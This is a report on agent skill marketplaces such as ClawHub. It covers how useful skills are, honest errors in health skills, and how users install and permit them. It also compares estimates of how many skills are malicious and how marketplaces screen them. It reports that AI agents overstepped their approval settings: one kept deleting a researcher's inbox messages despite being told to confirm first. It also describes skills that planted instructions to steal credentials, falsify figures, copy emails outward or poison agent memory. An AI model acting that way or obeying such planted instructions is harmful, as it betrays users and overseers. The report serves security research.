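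These findings all concern skills that a contributor chose for the task, whereas marketplace users must choose without that help. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 87 tasks on three models in each of three hosts. On 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some pairings of model and host and hurt others. A good result with one pairing is therefore weak evidence that a skill will help another.

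Cheng and colleagues also took the 23 tasks that come with a single skill and searched for alternatives among 37,596 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace. In 23% of comparisons, a lower-ranked skill did better than the one that looked most relevant. Ranking the candidates by whether they covered the operations the task required raised the first choice's success rate by 4 to 6 points, or roughly one more task in 23. Cheng and colleagues add that SWE-Skills-Bench, a separate test on software projects, found limited gains, and some losses where a skill's guidance conflicted with the project. A well-chosen skill can help a great deal, but the average gain on SkillsBench probably overstates the benefit of a skill that somebody finds by searching.

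### Honest error in specialist subjects

Among specialist subjects, health has the best evidence on skills. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 557 health skills among 58,159 on ClawHub in April 2026. They came from 233 contributors, five of whom had written a third of the skills. The largest group, 37.1%, was for patients and other consumers, and 20.3% were for clinicians. Only 163 of the 557 included a disclaimer or a statement of what the skill was not for.

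The study doesn't establish how many of the people who wrote the skills had medical training. Xu and colleagues worry that technically active developers will keep shaping these skills unless it becomes easier for clinicians to contribute. Few people seemed to be using the skills at the time. The most popular of them had 230 installs, compared with 6,100 for the most popular skill on the platform.

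Xu and colleagues had a language model rate each skill for technical risk, such as whether it could run arbitrary code, and separately for its effect on medical decisions. The model placed only eight skills in the highest category of technical risk, but it rated 307, more than half, as able to influence or drive a clinical decision. Xu and colleagues point out that a skill can change what a patient does even if it only produces text. The ratings are based on the skills' files, not on observed use, so they measure potential rather than actual harm.

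The same problem can arise in law and finance. A skill for tenants could give the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, and one for freelancers could apply a tax rule from another country. Good skills don't make an agent reliable in these fields either. Agents with selected skills failed two-thirds of the time on SkillsBench's nine finance and economics tasks.

A malicious skill usually does something its description leaves out, such as sending a user's files to a stranger, and a reviewer can look for that mismatch without knowing anything about the skill's subject. The medication schedule is an honest mistake and has no such mismatch. Its instruction is bad advice, and to see that, a reviewer needs to know about medicines, and perhaps which medicine the user takes.

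Technical restrictions also help less. A host can block a skill from reading private files or contacting unknown servers, but a reminder to take two tablets needs only permission to send reminders, and the man installed the skill to get reminders. The remedy also differs. Banning the carer would punish somebody who would gladly fix the line if a pharmacist pointed it out, and would remove an otherwise useful routine. Somebody who publishes malware doesn't want to fix it, and may rewrite it to get past the next check.

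Catching honest mistakes therefore takes subject knowledge, and there has been some work on automating part of that review. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) presents an audit system for medical research skills and compares its ratings with experts' ratings. In this preliminary test, the system's ratings differed from the experts' by less than the experts' ratings differed from one another. That is encouraging, though it also means that the experts disagreed among themselves. The system is for skills that researchers use, and a skill that tells patients what to do about a missed tablet would need its own checks.

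## What users see, choose and permit when they install a skill

A marketplace can't count on a pharmacist to read every medication skill, so the person installing one has to do much of the judging. The OpenClaw user who installed the carer's schedule had some information at each step, but he couldn't always use it.

### From search to first use

A user searches ClawHub for a medication reminder and opens a carer's listing. The page shows her description, a one-word audit label, a command for installing the skill, and then the skill's own text. ClawHub's *Skill Sandbox*, a listing from May 2026, has the same layout and is labelled "Warn". Skill Sandbox is a tool for testing suspicious skills, and a visitor can't tell from the label alone whether the scanners flagged signs of malice or only the risky operations such a tool has to perform.

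The label summarizes automated scans, and the user can open the full results. ClawHub's *Openclaw Sage*, the audit page for a skill that fetches OpenClaw's documentation, describes the skill as coherent but advises against "binding services to 0.0.0.0" unless the user understands the exposure. That setting can let other machines reach a program on the user's computer. Users who don't know this can't act on the advice, so they have to trust the label or ignore it.

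The carer's mistake is also on the page in plain English. Line 4 takes a few seconds to read, but to catch the mistake he has to read the line and suspect that it's wrong. He would be less likely to notice it in a longer skill with scripts.

Installation takes one command. OpenClaw's *Skills* page also documents a command that fetches ClawHub's verification record for a skill, but users have to know about it and run it themselves. By default, OpenClaw doesn't restrict which installed skills an agent may use.

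The skill format doesn't require authors to declare what a skill will use, so an installer can't show users a dependable list, as a phone can when an app requests camera access. Li and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's original plugins, which users switched on for each conversation and which could do only what their formal descriptions allowed. Once a user approves a skill, it can read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval, unless the host intervenes.

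He may not even notice the skill's first use. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people often understand agents mainly through what they can see. The man sees the reminder but not the line that produced it, and he probably knows less than those practitioners about what could have caused it.

### When the agent installs the skill

A user might never see a skill's listing if the agent installs the skill itself. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) lists installing marketplace extensions autonomously among the things OpenClaw can do. An audit page on skills.sh (2026) describes, for example, a skill that tells the agent to search ClawHub and install skills from it into the current session. The audit rates this skill a medium risk because the newly installed skills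 can then alter the agent's behaviour.

If the man only asked for help remembering his tablets, an assistant set up like this could install the carer's skill for him. He would have agreed to the result without choosing the skill, and the audit label and the owner's name would matter only if the agent looked them up and took them into account.

OpenClaw agents can also write and revise their own skills. The host applies each change immediately and only then notifies the user, who can undo it because the host keeps the previous version.

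OpenClaw lets whoever runs the system supply a local program that inspects each skill before installation continues. This check runs no matter who starts the installation, and it also covers updates. A company may have someone who can write such a program, but a home user would have to write or find one.

### Downloads, stars and comments

A user who can't judge a skill's text may go by its popularity instead. In June 2026, the median listing on ClawHub had 515 downloads, and the top tenth of listings accounted for 46.93% of the 62.3 million total. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 1% received 21.36% of all downloads, or roughly 20,000 per listing, while the bottom half received 18.79%.

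Download counts, like install counts, don't measure the number of people using a skill. Someone who sets up two computers may be counted twice, and a program that collects skills for research may be counted without ever using one. Someone who deletes a skill an hour after downloading it counts as much as someone who relies on it daily. ClawHub's count also leaves out copies that people take from GitHub. Even the less popular half of the listings averaged about 360 downloads each, which may mean that some downloads are automated.

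Xu and colleagues reported 6,100 installs for ClawHub's most popular skill in April, less than a third of the average download count for the top 1% of skills two months later. This gap doesn't show how many downloads led to real use, because the dates differ and the install counter undercounts. But a user who compares two skills needs to be sure that both numbers measure the same thing.

Feedback from other users is scarce. In June, 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had any comments. By then ClawHub had also stopped showing the text of comments. Because most listings have no feedback, users can infer very little about a particular skill from its absence.

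Xiong and Zhang also tested whether simple features of a June listing predicted that it would still be there in July. They chose seven: downloads, having any stars, having more than one version, the number of versions, the number of files, having scripts and the number of scripts. For each one they calculated a rank-biserial correlation:

*r* = 2*U* / (*n*₁*n*₂) − 1

Here *n*₁ is the number of listings that stayed and *n*₂ the number that disappeared. *U* is the number of pairs, with one listing from each group, in which the listing that stayed had the higher value. A tie counts as half a pair. If a feature doesn't separate the groups at all, *r* is 0.

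For downloads, *r* was −0.19 in a sample from March and +0.20 among all June listings. The June value means the listing that stayed had more downloads in about 60% of pairs. But among the June listings that already existed in March, *r* was −0.35, so the listing that stayed had more downloads in only about 32% of pairs.

Age explains part of this reversal. Newer listings had had less time to collect downloads and were less likely to stay listed (96.7% stayed, compared with 98.5% of older listings). A high download count in the full set was therefore partly a sign of age. All seven features, including download count, had positive correlations in the full June set, some of them close to zero, and negative correlations among the older listings.

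Staying listed is a poor measure of a skill's quality. The carer's schedule could stay up for years with its mistake uncorrected, and 97.54% of all June listings were still up in July. If downloads and stars can't reliably predict whether a skill will still be listed next month, they are a weak basis for trusting its instructions, though the test doesn't show that popular skills are worse than others.

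### Signs of privileged actions

Most skills on ClawHub mention something that could affect a user's computer, accounts or data. Xiong and Zhang wrote twelve rules, one for each kind of privileged action, such as writing files, running commands, using the network, handling passwords and keys, or deleting things. Each rule first checks the header of SKILL.md for a field that declares the action. If there is none, it searches the skill for text that suggests the action, such as a block of commands, a web address or words associated with passwords.

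Of the 64,324 skills that the software could read, 85.06% matched at least one rule and 25.25% matched four or more. Command execution appeared in 58.08%, network access in 57.06% and destructive actions in 1.61%. Almost all of the 153,986 matches came from the text searches, and only 450 came from declared fields. A marketplace that relied on authors' declarations would therefore learn very little about what the skills do.

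A match shows only that certain words or symbols appear in a skill, not that the agent will perform the action, that the host will allow it or that anybody means harm. A web search skill has to use the network, and a link to a help page could match the same rule as an instruction to upload a file. The rules can also miss actions. The carer's skill contains no commands, web addresses or passwords, so it might match few rules or none, yet it gets an assistant to create a file, schedule a job and message a relative. Xiong and Zhang haven't yet checked the rules against hand-labelled skills, so the share of false matches is unknown.

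Among readable skills with no stars or comments, 84.34% matched at least one rule, about the same as overall. Skills with comments matched more rules on average, 2.92 compared with 2.32. Still, 42,160 skills had signs of privileged actions and no visible sign that any user had looked at them closely. Xiong and Zhang suggest that marketplaces could use the rules, once validated, to decide which skills to review first, but not to block skills automatically.

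### What a host can restrict

Since skills don't reliably declare what they need, the host has to set the limits.

**Tool permissions** determine which tools the agent may use. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes settings that range from blocking all commands to running them all without asking. In between, the user can list permitted programs and have OpenClaw ask about anything else. One optional setting automatically permits programs that installed skills refer to. This is convenient, but it lets a skill's author influence the list that is supposed to restrict the skill. OpenClaw can also hide skills from an agent, but according to its documentation, this doesn't stop the agent from running commands.

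People tend to think about consequences rather than tools, and rules such as "never delete anything" are hard to enforce. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a prototype that used a language model to sort tools by the likely effects of what their descriptions said they did. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the prototype let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

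**Confirmation prompts** pause the agent until the user agrees. The host's software has to enforce the pause, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. Yan describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking and didn't stop when she told it to.

**Sandboxes** are closed environments that keep an agent away from the rest of the computer. They limit the damage an agent can do, but it can still misuse any files or accounts inside. Li and colleagues add that nobody can tell whether a sandbox is restrictive enough for a particular skill, because skills don't have to state what they need.

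Separate accounts and keys limit what a misled agent can reach. For example, if OpenClaw runs under its own limited account on the computer, an attacker who takes control of it should get only that account's files. A separate key for a paid service, with its own spending limit, would cap the bill.

### Defaults in current hosts

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested tool permissions in five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They did not test permissions for skills, but skills act through the same tools. The table combines their results with documentation on adding skills, from Anthropic (*Use skills in Claude*), OpenAI (*Skills in ChatGPT*) and OpenClaw.

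| Host | Adding a skill | Permission to act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | One command, from ClawHub, skills.sh or a Git repository | In May 2026, ran commands without asking unless the user tightened the settings |
| Claude, chat | On any plan, the user uploads a ZIP file and switches the skill on | Asks by default, but sometimes approves an action itself |
| Claude Cowork, desktop agent | Can use skills that colleagues share or publish | Asks by default; the user can't withdraw folder access within an existing session |
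| ChatGPT, chat | On Business, Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu plans; scans every upload | Asks about every action that needs permission |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Not described separately | No permission settings for its remote browser |
| Codex | Supports skills; rules may differ from ChatGPT's | Asks by default; automatic review is off unless the user turns it on |

OpenClaw's entry comes from the May version of *Exec approvals*. The July version still explains how to turn prompts off but no longer states which setting is the default. Zheng and colleagues add that, since spring 2026, OpenClaw has run commands in a sandbox by default if sandbox software is available. An ordinary user may not know whether it is. Sandbox mode was absent or off on their Linux test computer.

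Michael and Roesner chose the "Needs approval" setting in Claude, but it created an email draft without asking. Claude later explained that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to turn this behaviour off without cutting off all access to the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode, working through a remote browser, opened Gmail without the approval that an ordinary chat required for the same action. Neither action is necessarily harmful, but in both cases the user had less control than the settings implied.

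A skill can also move to a host with fewer restrictions. If a person signs in to Claude Code with the same account they use for Claude, the skills they have switched on in Claude's settings load there too. Claude Code checks for changes about every ten minutes, though users can turn the syncing off. A skill in Claude Code can have the user's full local privileges, although Li and colleagues note that Claude Code now offers ways to isolate it. Somebody who accepted a skill for use in a web chat may therefore also have accepted it for their own computer.

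### Organisations and households

An organisation can appoint somebody to choose its skills. In ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, administrators decide which roles may create, upload, share or install skills, and they can delete a skill for everybody in the workspace. Where the skills page is available, it lists each skill's owner, its number of users and how often people used it over the past 30 days. These figures measure use much better than a ClawHub download count, but outsiders can't see them.

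Owners of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can supply skills to all their members and require a review before a member publishes one to the organisation's library. If they require review, members stay on the approved version until a reviewer accepts the next one. When one colleague shares a skill directly with another, the recipient has to switch it on, but later changes arrive automatically. Administrators can see the names of skills that members upload for themselves, but not the files. Some skills may therefore reach users in a managed organisation without anybody else having read them.

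A hospital using these controls could have a pharmacist read the medication schedule before any staff used it, but the man at home has no pharmacist, and the vendor's automated checks may not cover him either. Anthropic describes skill scanning only for Enterprise plans that have turned it on. It advises everyone else to install skills only from trusted sources and to read the files in less trusted ones, especially "code dependencies and bundled resources". OpenAI scans every upload and may block a skill or mark it as needing review, but it offers skills only on plans for organisations, and the scan doesn't replace the user's own judgement. A user may also install a skill while looking for something else, because plugins can contain skills.

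### How people answer permission prompts

No published study seems to have tested how people respond to warnings on skill listings. The closest evidence is Yan's August 2026 experiment on permission prompts, with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

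One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%), or 32% excluding a fairly harmless call to the airport that most of them approved. But 12 people let the assistant read private messages, 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

For a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven overreaching actions, and people approved 46.1% of them. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group saw fewer prompts than the first, about 11 compared with 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions it was asked about.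 The rules blocked less overreach than asking every time.

People in all three groups reported feeling in control. That is worrying for hosts that rely on prompts, because users who let unwanted actions through may not realise they have a problem. Participants may have been less careful than usual, though, because they had no real money or messages at stake and spent about 11 minutes on the experiment. Yan also recruited some of the third group separately, so its comparison with the others isn't fully randomised.

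Real use could be worse in one respect, because people may tire of prompts over weeks. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* adjusted how closely they monitored agents to the perceived risk, their trust in the agent, their time and their fatigue. They also cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. An undo button may therefore help everyday users more than another prompt, at least for actions that a host can reverse.

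### A guide for non-technical users

Zheng and colleagues wrote their June 2026 guide for OpenClaw users without technical training. It explains seven risks and condenses the defences into a one-page reference card. They describe each defence as a concrete action that doesn't require specialist security knowledge, but some are much easier than others:

| Advice on the card | How far a non-technical user could follow it |
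|---|---|
| Run OpenClaw under a standard user account, never as administrator | Hard: it means moving a running system to a new account and reconnecting its chat apps |
| Install plugins only from ClawHub and scan them automatically | Easy, but ClawHub is open to almost anyone |
| Turn on the sandbox and check sensitive actions afterwards | Mixed: newer versions may turn it on automatically, but checking means reading logs |
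| Back up important data and require confirmation for risky actions | Copying files is easy; changing the confirmation settings is harder |
| Never paste keys or passwords into a chat; keep them in a settings file | The first half is easy; the second means editing a configuration file |
| Use prepaid credit with a monthly limit | Easy, and it works even if OpenClaw malfunctions |
| Back up before updating, read the release notes and test first | Backing up is manageable; judging the notes takes some knowledge |

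The longer text recommends more steps, some of which are work for a developer, such as fixing the versions of the software components that a skill depends on and blocking certain scripts during installation.

Zheng and colleagues seem to have expected difficulties, because they also made Aegis4All, a skill that checks a user's settings and helps fix them. It could not carry out the first item on the card, moving OpenClaw to a new account, because that would have shut down the agent doing the work. It left that step to the user.

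They then tried the tool with ten volunteers who had no background in computing. All ten completed the scan and made at least one repair, and their average security score rose from 67.75 to 83.30 out of 100. Six finished all the repairs, and all six were among the seven who said they had a basic understanding of the repair instructions. The other three found the instructions confusing. The volunteers' confidence in changing settings rose only from 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5. The study had no comparison group, and the score came from the tool itself, so the results don't show whether the volunteers were safer in daily use. They do suggest that a scanner is of limited help to people who can't follow the repair instructions.

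Aegis4All also adds 146 lines of safety rules to the agent's standing instructions. The model may well follow them, but like the researcher's instruction to confirm before acting, they are text and don't restrict the agent's tools. Aegis4All is also a skill on ClawHub, so a user who wants protection from strangers' skills has to trust another stranger's skill to provide it.

OpenClaw's own documentation includes advice to read a skill's instructions, but the card does not. For the man with the blood-pressure tablets, this would be the most useful step. He could read the four lines about medicines without understanding sandboxes or keys, and if he wasn't sure about the last one, he could ask a pharmacist.

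## What harmful skills have been found and how common they are

Estimates of the share of skills that are harmful range from about one in a thousand to nearly half. The low estimates count skills that someone examined and judged malicious. The high ones count every skill a scanner flagged, and a scanner may flag a skill just because it runs commands or handles passwords.

### Malicious, exploitable, careless or merely powerful

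Surveys often add together four cases that call for different responses:

- **Malicious:** the author designed the skill to harm or deceive its user. Koi (2026), a security company, found a weather skill on ClawHub that sent the assistant's settings file, which can hold passwords and keys, to a stranger.
- **Exploitable:** the author is honest, but the skill has a weakness that somebody else could use. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Or Not*, found 121 skills on skills.sh and another index, SkillsDirectory, that depended on seven repositories a stranger could have taken over. They warned both marketplaces.
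- **Careless with secrets:** the skill exposes a password or key. Among 238,180 skills, Holzbauer and colleagues found only 12 credentials that still worked. The first victim here is usually the author, because a stranger can run up charges on the author's account.
- **Merely powerful:** the skill does something sensitive because its job requires it. ESET, an antivirus company, describes one that gives an agent a credit card with a spending allowance. Nothing is wrong with it unless the agent misuses the card or the author later changes the skill.

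Yang and colleagues sort skills by their author's intent and by whether their behaviour can do damage. They call a skill "risky" if its purpose is legitimate but its behaviour could cause harm, which would cover many exploitable and careless skills. They call a skill "suspicious" if nobody can determine its intent from the files. This class is useful because researchers would otherwise have to label every doubtful skill "malicious" or "benign".

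The carer's medication schedule fits none of the four cases, so a security survey would probably pass it.

### The ClawHub campaign of February 2026

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw assistant. Koi reported that 341 of them (11.9%) were malicious and that Yomtov had validated every finding. It traced 335 to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. *ClawHavoc*, a later analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the discovery to 1 February.

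The attackers disguised their skills as tools that people were likely to search for. By Koi's count, 111 of the skills were presented as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 17 as connections to Gmail, calendars and other Google services. Another 29 had names that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software. In the setup notes, the attackers asked users to install an extra program, which was the malware.

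The malware on Macs was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows version could record what people typed. Two of the six malicious skills outside the main campaign gave the attacker control of the whole computer.

What victims lost is unknown. Koi describes what the malware could steal, but doesn't say how many people were affected or how much money was taken. *OpenClaw's Top Skill*, a blog post by Xcitium, another security company, reports almost 7,000 downloads of malicious skills connected to the campaign's server. Downloads don't measure the number of people affected, and a user who installed the skill but didn't run the extra program would have escaped harm. People who did run it could still have had serious losses,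 particularly if they had money in a wallet on the same machine.

Koi gave ClawHub the full list of malicious skills for removal. OpenClaw let users report skills (The Hacker News, 2026), though almost anyone could still upload one. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, OpenClaw also partnered with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. ClawHub began scanning skills and rescanning them daily, labeling suspicious ones and blocking those that VirusTotal judged malicious.

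Antiy found that ClawHub's clean-up had made some of the malicious skills unsearchable but had missed others. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the new checks hadn't blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

Counts of malicious skills also kept rising. On 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, Koi updated its total to 824. That is equivalent to 7.7%, but it probably isn't the share of listed skills that were malicious, because Koi's total appears to include skills that ClawHub had already removed. Antiy counted at least 1,184 malicious skills over ClawHub's history, but this can't be converted to a percentage because nobody seems to have published a count of every skill ClawHub had ever listed.

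The 11.9% also depends almost entirely on one group of attackers. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. VirusTotal (2026) reported a similar concentration on 2 February. It had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and traced 314 malicious ones to a single account. So Koi's February figure is good evidence of what a user browsing ClawHub that week would have met, but not of how many skill authors are dishonest.

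Koi had an interest in the result because it sells protection against this kind of software, and its report promotes Clawdex, a tool it built to check skills. But it published the names of all 341 skills, so outsiders could check its findings, at least while the files were still available.

### Three percentages from one sample

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh for *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report dated 5 February. They work at Snyk, which sells security tools to developers. They reported 76 confirmed malicious payloads, or about 1.9% of the skills if each payload belongs to a different skill. They also reported that 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical security issue. Holzbauer and colleagues cite the same study as finding security weaknesses, such as keys written into the text,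 in 36.82% of the skills.

That last percentage comes to 1,467 skills. The title of Snyk's blog post, as Holzbauer and colleagues cite it, includes the phrase "1467 Malicious Payloads", which is about 19 times the number that the report describes as confirmed. The headline seems to have moved skills from one category to another, and somebody who read only the headline would think that more than a third of skills were malicious.

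Snyk's 1.9% is far below Koi's 11.9%, although they published within days of each other. Part of the gap must come from the samples, since Snyk's included skills.sh, while the February campaign was on ClawHub. Removals may explain some of the rest. At least eight of the malicious skills were still public on ClawHub when Snyk published, which suggests that many of the others were already gone.

A third company, Bitdefender, reported that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the first few weeks carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42. That figure may not hold for the whole marketplace, because it covers only the skills Bitdefender chose to analyse.

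### The larger surveys

Holzbauer and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills from SkillsMP and a second site, skills.rest. The survey's researchers had collected 42,447 skills and checked this subset for 14 patterns in four categories, using a detector that combined fixed rules with a language model. The most common categories were patterns that could send data out (13.3%) or give a skill more access than it should have (11.8%). Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of a vulnerability.

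The 26.1% therefore mostly measures exploitable skills. The same survey found high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent" in 5.2% of skills, which would be roughly 1,600. But a detector only examines a skill's contents and can't confirm the author's intent, so these skills would need further investigation to establish that they are malicious.

An analysis of 98,380 skills, involving some of the same researchers, confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. These skills came from the format's first three months, before Koi uncovered the ClawHub campaign. Yang and colleagues, who needed reliable examples for testing scanners, later checked all 157 by hand and agreed that only 95 were malicious. They judged 34 to be benign and classed the other 28 as "risky" or "suspicious". Counting only the 95, the malicious share falls to just under 0.10%.

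Yang and colleagues rechecked only the skills that the original analysis had called malicious. Any malicious skills that the analysis missed among the other 98,223 would still be uncounted, so the true share in this collection may well be higher than 0.10%.

Another collection held 703 supposedly malicious skills from public registries, but only 193 remained after duplicates were removed, and 148 of those were confirmed as malicious. An estimate of users' exposure should include duplicates, because a user could install any copy, but a count of different attacks should include each text only once.

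### What repository context changed

*Malicious Or Not* has the widest gap between its first and last figures. In early 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory.

These three percentages aren't a valid way to rank the marketplaces by safety, because each marketplace used different scanners. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same Cisco scanner on both ClawHub and skills.sh, it flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh. Most of the apparent difference disappeared, and the rest may partly reflect the kind of skill on each site, since 44.1% of ClawHub's skills included a script, compared with at most 15.7% elsewhere.

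The reported rate depends just as much on how many scanners must flag a skill before it is counted. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), while all five flagged 33 (0.12%).

Holzbauer and colleagues then asked whether flagged skills still looked bad alongside the rest of their repositories. They worked in steps:

1. They kept skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had rated as high risk. This gave 8,153 pairs, each a skill and a repository containing it. They left out ClawHub, which stores skills without a surrounding repository.
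2. They drew 3,000 pairs at random and obtained the data for 2,887.
3. A language model compared each skill with the repository's code and documentation, and judged whether the repository itself appeared malicious.
4. In 15 cases the repository looked suspicious and wasn't simply a security tool.

The final share is 15 out of 2,887, or 0.52%.

The 0.52% is a share of a sample of pairs that two tools had already rated as dangerous, not of all skills. The same rate across all 8,153 pairs would give about 42 suspicious cases. That estimate would leave out ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place, and anything that either tool had failed to flag.

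The method can also miss a malicious skill if an attacker adds it to a large, otherwise honest repository. As a check, two researchers tried to review 20 flagged repositories by hand. They could open 18 and judged all of them benign. This supports the view that most flags are false alarms, but with so small a sample, as many as about 15% of flagged repositories could still be suspicious. I read the study as evidence that scanner flags greatly overstate malice, but I would treat the exact figure of 0.52% with caution.

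### Reports from later in 2026

ESET (2026) analysed 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May. It classed 25,000 (2.8%) as suspicious and more than 3,000 (about 0.33%) as malicious. It also found harmless but useless "security" skills, which could leave users believing they were protected.

Tech Edition's *ESET commits €40 million to AI security* gives the same two counts, but out of a total of nearly 800,000 unique skills, which puts the malicious share closer to 0.38%. Updates may explain the difference, since 28% of the skills in an earlier ESET scan were new versions of existing ones. The investment gives ESET a commercial reason to stress the threat, though the malicious share it reports is among the lowest that any vendor has published.

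Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ESET warns of AI abuse & quishing surge in attacks* that ESET's count of malicious skills rose fivefold between March and May. The total number of skills was also growing quickly, so the malicious share may have risen much less.

VirusTotal's October figures are far higher. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills, of which the company classed 6,637 (18.5%) as malicious. But people or services had submitted these skills to VirusTotal for scanning, so they are not a sample of any marketplace. People may be more likely to submit a skill that already worries them.

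About 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code. The harmful part consisted of ordinary instructions to the agent. Some skills did harm other than stealing passwords. One for looking up World Health Organization statistics made the agent report zero malaria in Nigeria, whatever the real figure was. Another, for sales emails, sent a copy of each message to an outside address. Others added notes to the agent's long-term memory that can keep affecting its behaviour after the user removes the skill.

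VirusTotal found deliberate concealment in only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills, or 1.4%. In most of the rest, a person who read the files could have seen the harmful instruction, although it might have looked routine. This lends some support to the advice to read a skill before installing it. The malicious total also includes a few demonstrations that do no real damage, such as one that opens the computer's calculator. VirusTotal also has an interest in these results, because it recommends its own service for checking skills.

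Two other reports give counts but no usable total to compare them with. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered findings in November from Acronis, another security vendor. In August, Zenity Labs described attackers who copied existing skills and later altered the copies to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Some of those downloads may predate the harmful change, so the figure doesn't show how many victims there were.

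Yang and colleagues collected results from NVIDIA's skillspector, one of ClawHub's scanners, for 84,560 skills on the marketplace. The scanner advised against installing 45.8% of them and raised at least a low-level concern about 91.4%.

### The estimates side by side

| Date (2026) | Source | Population | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Survey cited by Holzbauer and colleagues | 31,132 skills from SkillsMP and skills.rest | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
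| Early in the year | Collection rechecked by Yang and colleagues | 98,380 public skills | Malicious: 157 at first, 95 after the recheck | 0.16%, then 0.10% |
| February | Koi (vendor) | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious | 11.9% |
| February | Bitdefender (vendor), cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills that Bitdefender analysed | Malicious payloads | About 17% |
| February | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (vendor) | 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh | Confirmed malicious payloads | 1.9% |
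| February | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (vendor) | The same 3,984 skills | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| March | Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub; skills.sh; SkillsDirectory | Flags from each marketplace's scanners | 46.8%; 23.0%; 6.0% |
| March | Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 pairs that two tools had flagged | Still suspicious in repository context | 0.52% |
| March to May | ESET (vendor) | 900,000 skills from popular repositories | Malicious | About 0.33% |
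| Second half | Yang and colleagues | 84,560 skills on ClawHub | One scanner's advice not to install | 45.8% |
| October | VirusTotal (vendor) | 35,878 skills submitted for scanning | Malicious | 18.5% |

Some of these rows can be compared. The two from Snyk describe the same skills, so the gap between 1.9% and 13.4% comes only from the definition. The counts of 157 and 95 differ because two groups of researchers judged the same files differently.

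ClawHub changed its scanners between March and the second half of the year, so the similar figures for those periods, 46.8% and 45.8%, don't show whether its skills became safer. The drop from Koi's 11.9% to ESET's 0.33% also doesn't show that the danger passed, because Koi audited one marketplace during an attack and ESET looked across many.

The closest estimates of the share of malicious skills across marketplaces are ESET's 0.33% and the 0.10% to 0.16% from the collection of 98,380 skills. Both cover large populations and are intended to count malicious skills rather than those with security weaknesses. They differ in period and method, and neither includes malicious skills that went undetected. If they are roughly right, a million published skills would include about 1,000 to 3,300 malicious ones.

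A user's risk could be well above or below that average, because people don't install skills at random. For example, someone looking for a cryptocurrency tool on ClawHub in the first days of February 2026 was searching the category where attackers had published the most skills.

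## How marketplaces review, re-check and remove skills

If only one in several hundred or one in a thousand published skills is malicious, a marketplace has to find the few bad ones without delaying the rest. ClawHub does most of this screening with software. OpenClaw changed the process several times during 2026, so articles from early in the year describe checks that have since changed.

### From upload to listing

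Suppose the carer publishes her medication schedule on ClawHub in late November 2026. She signs in with a GitHub account old enough to meet the minimum account age, though by June OpenClaw's *ClawHub* no longer stated that minimum. The account's age doesn't show who she is or whether she knows anything about medicines.

ClawHub first checks the form of the upload, including whether her account may publish under the name she chose. She can file the skill under up to three of 14 categories. The closest is "lifestyle", which covers health, travel, cooking and home, so it doesn't mark her skill as medical. She can also add up to five topics, but OpenClaw rejects words such as "verified", "certified" and "trusted" so that authors can't use topics to endorse their own skills.

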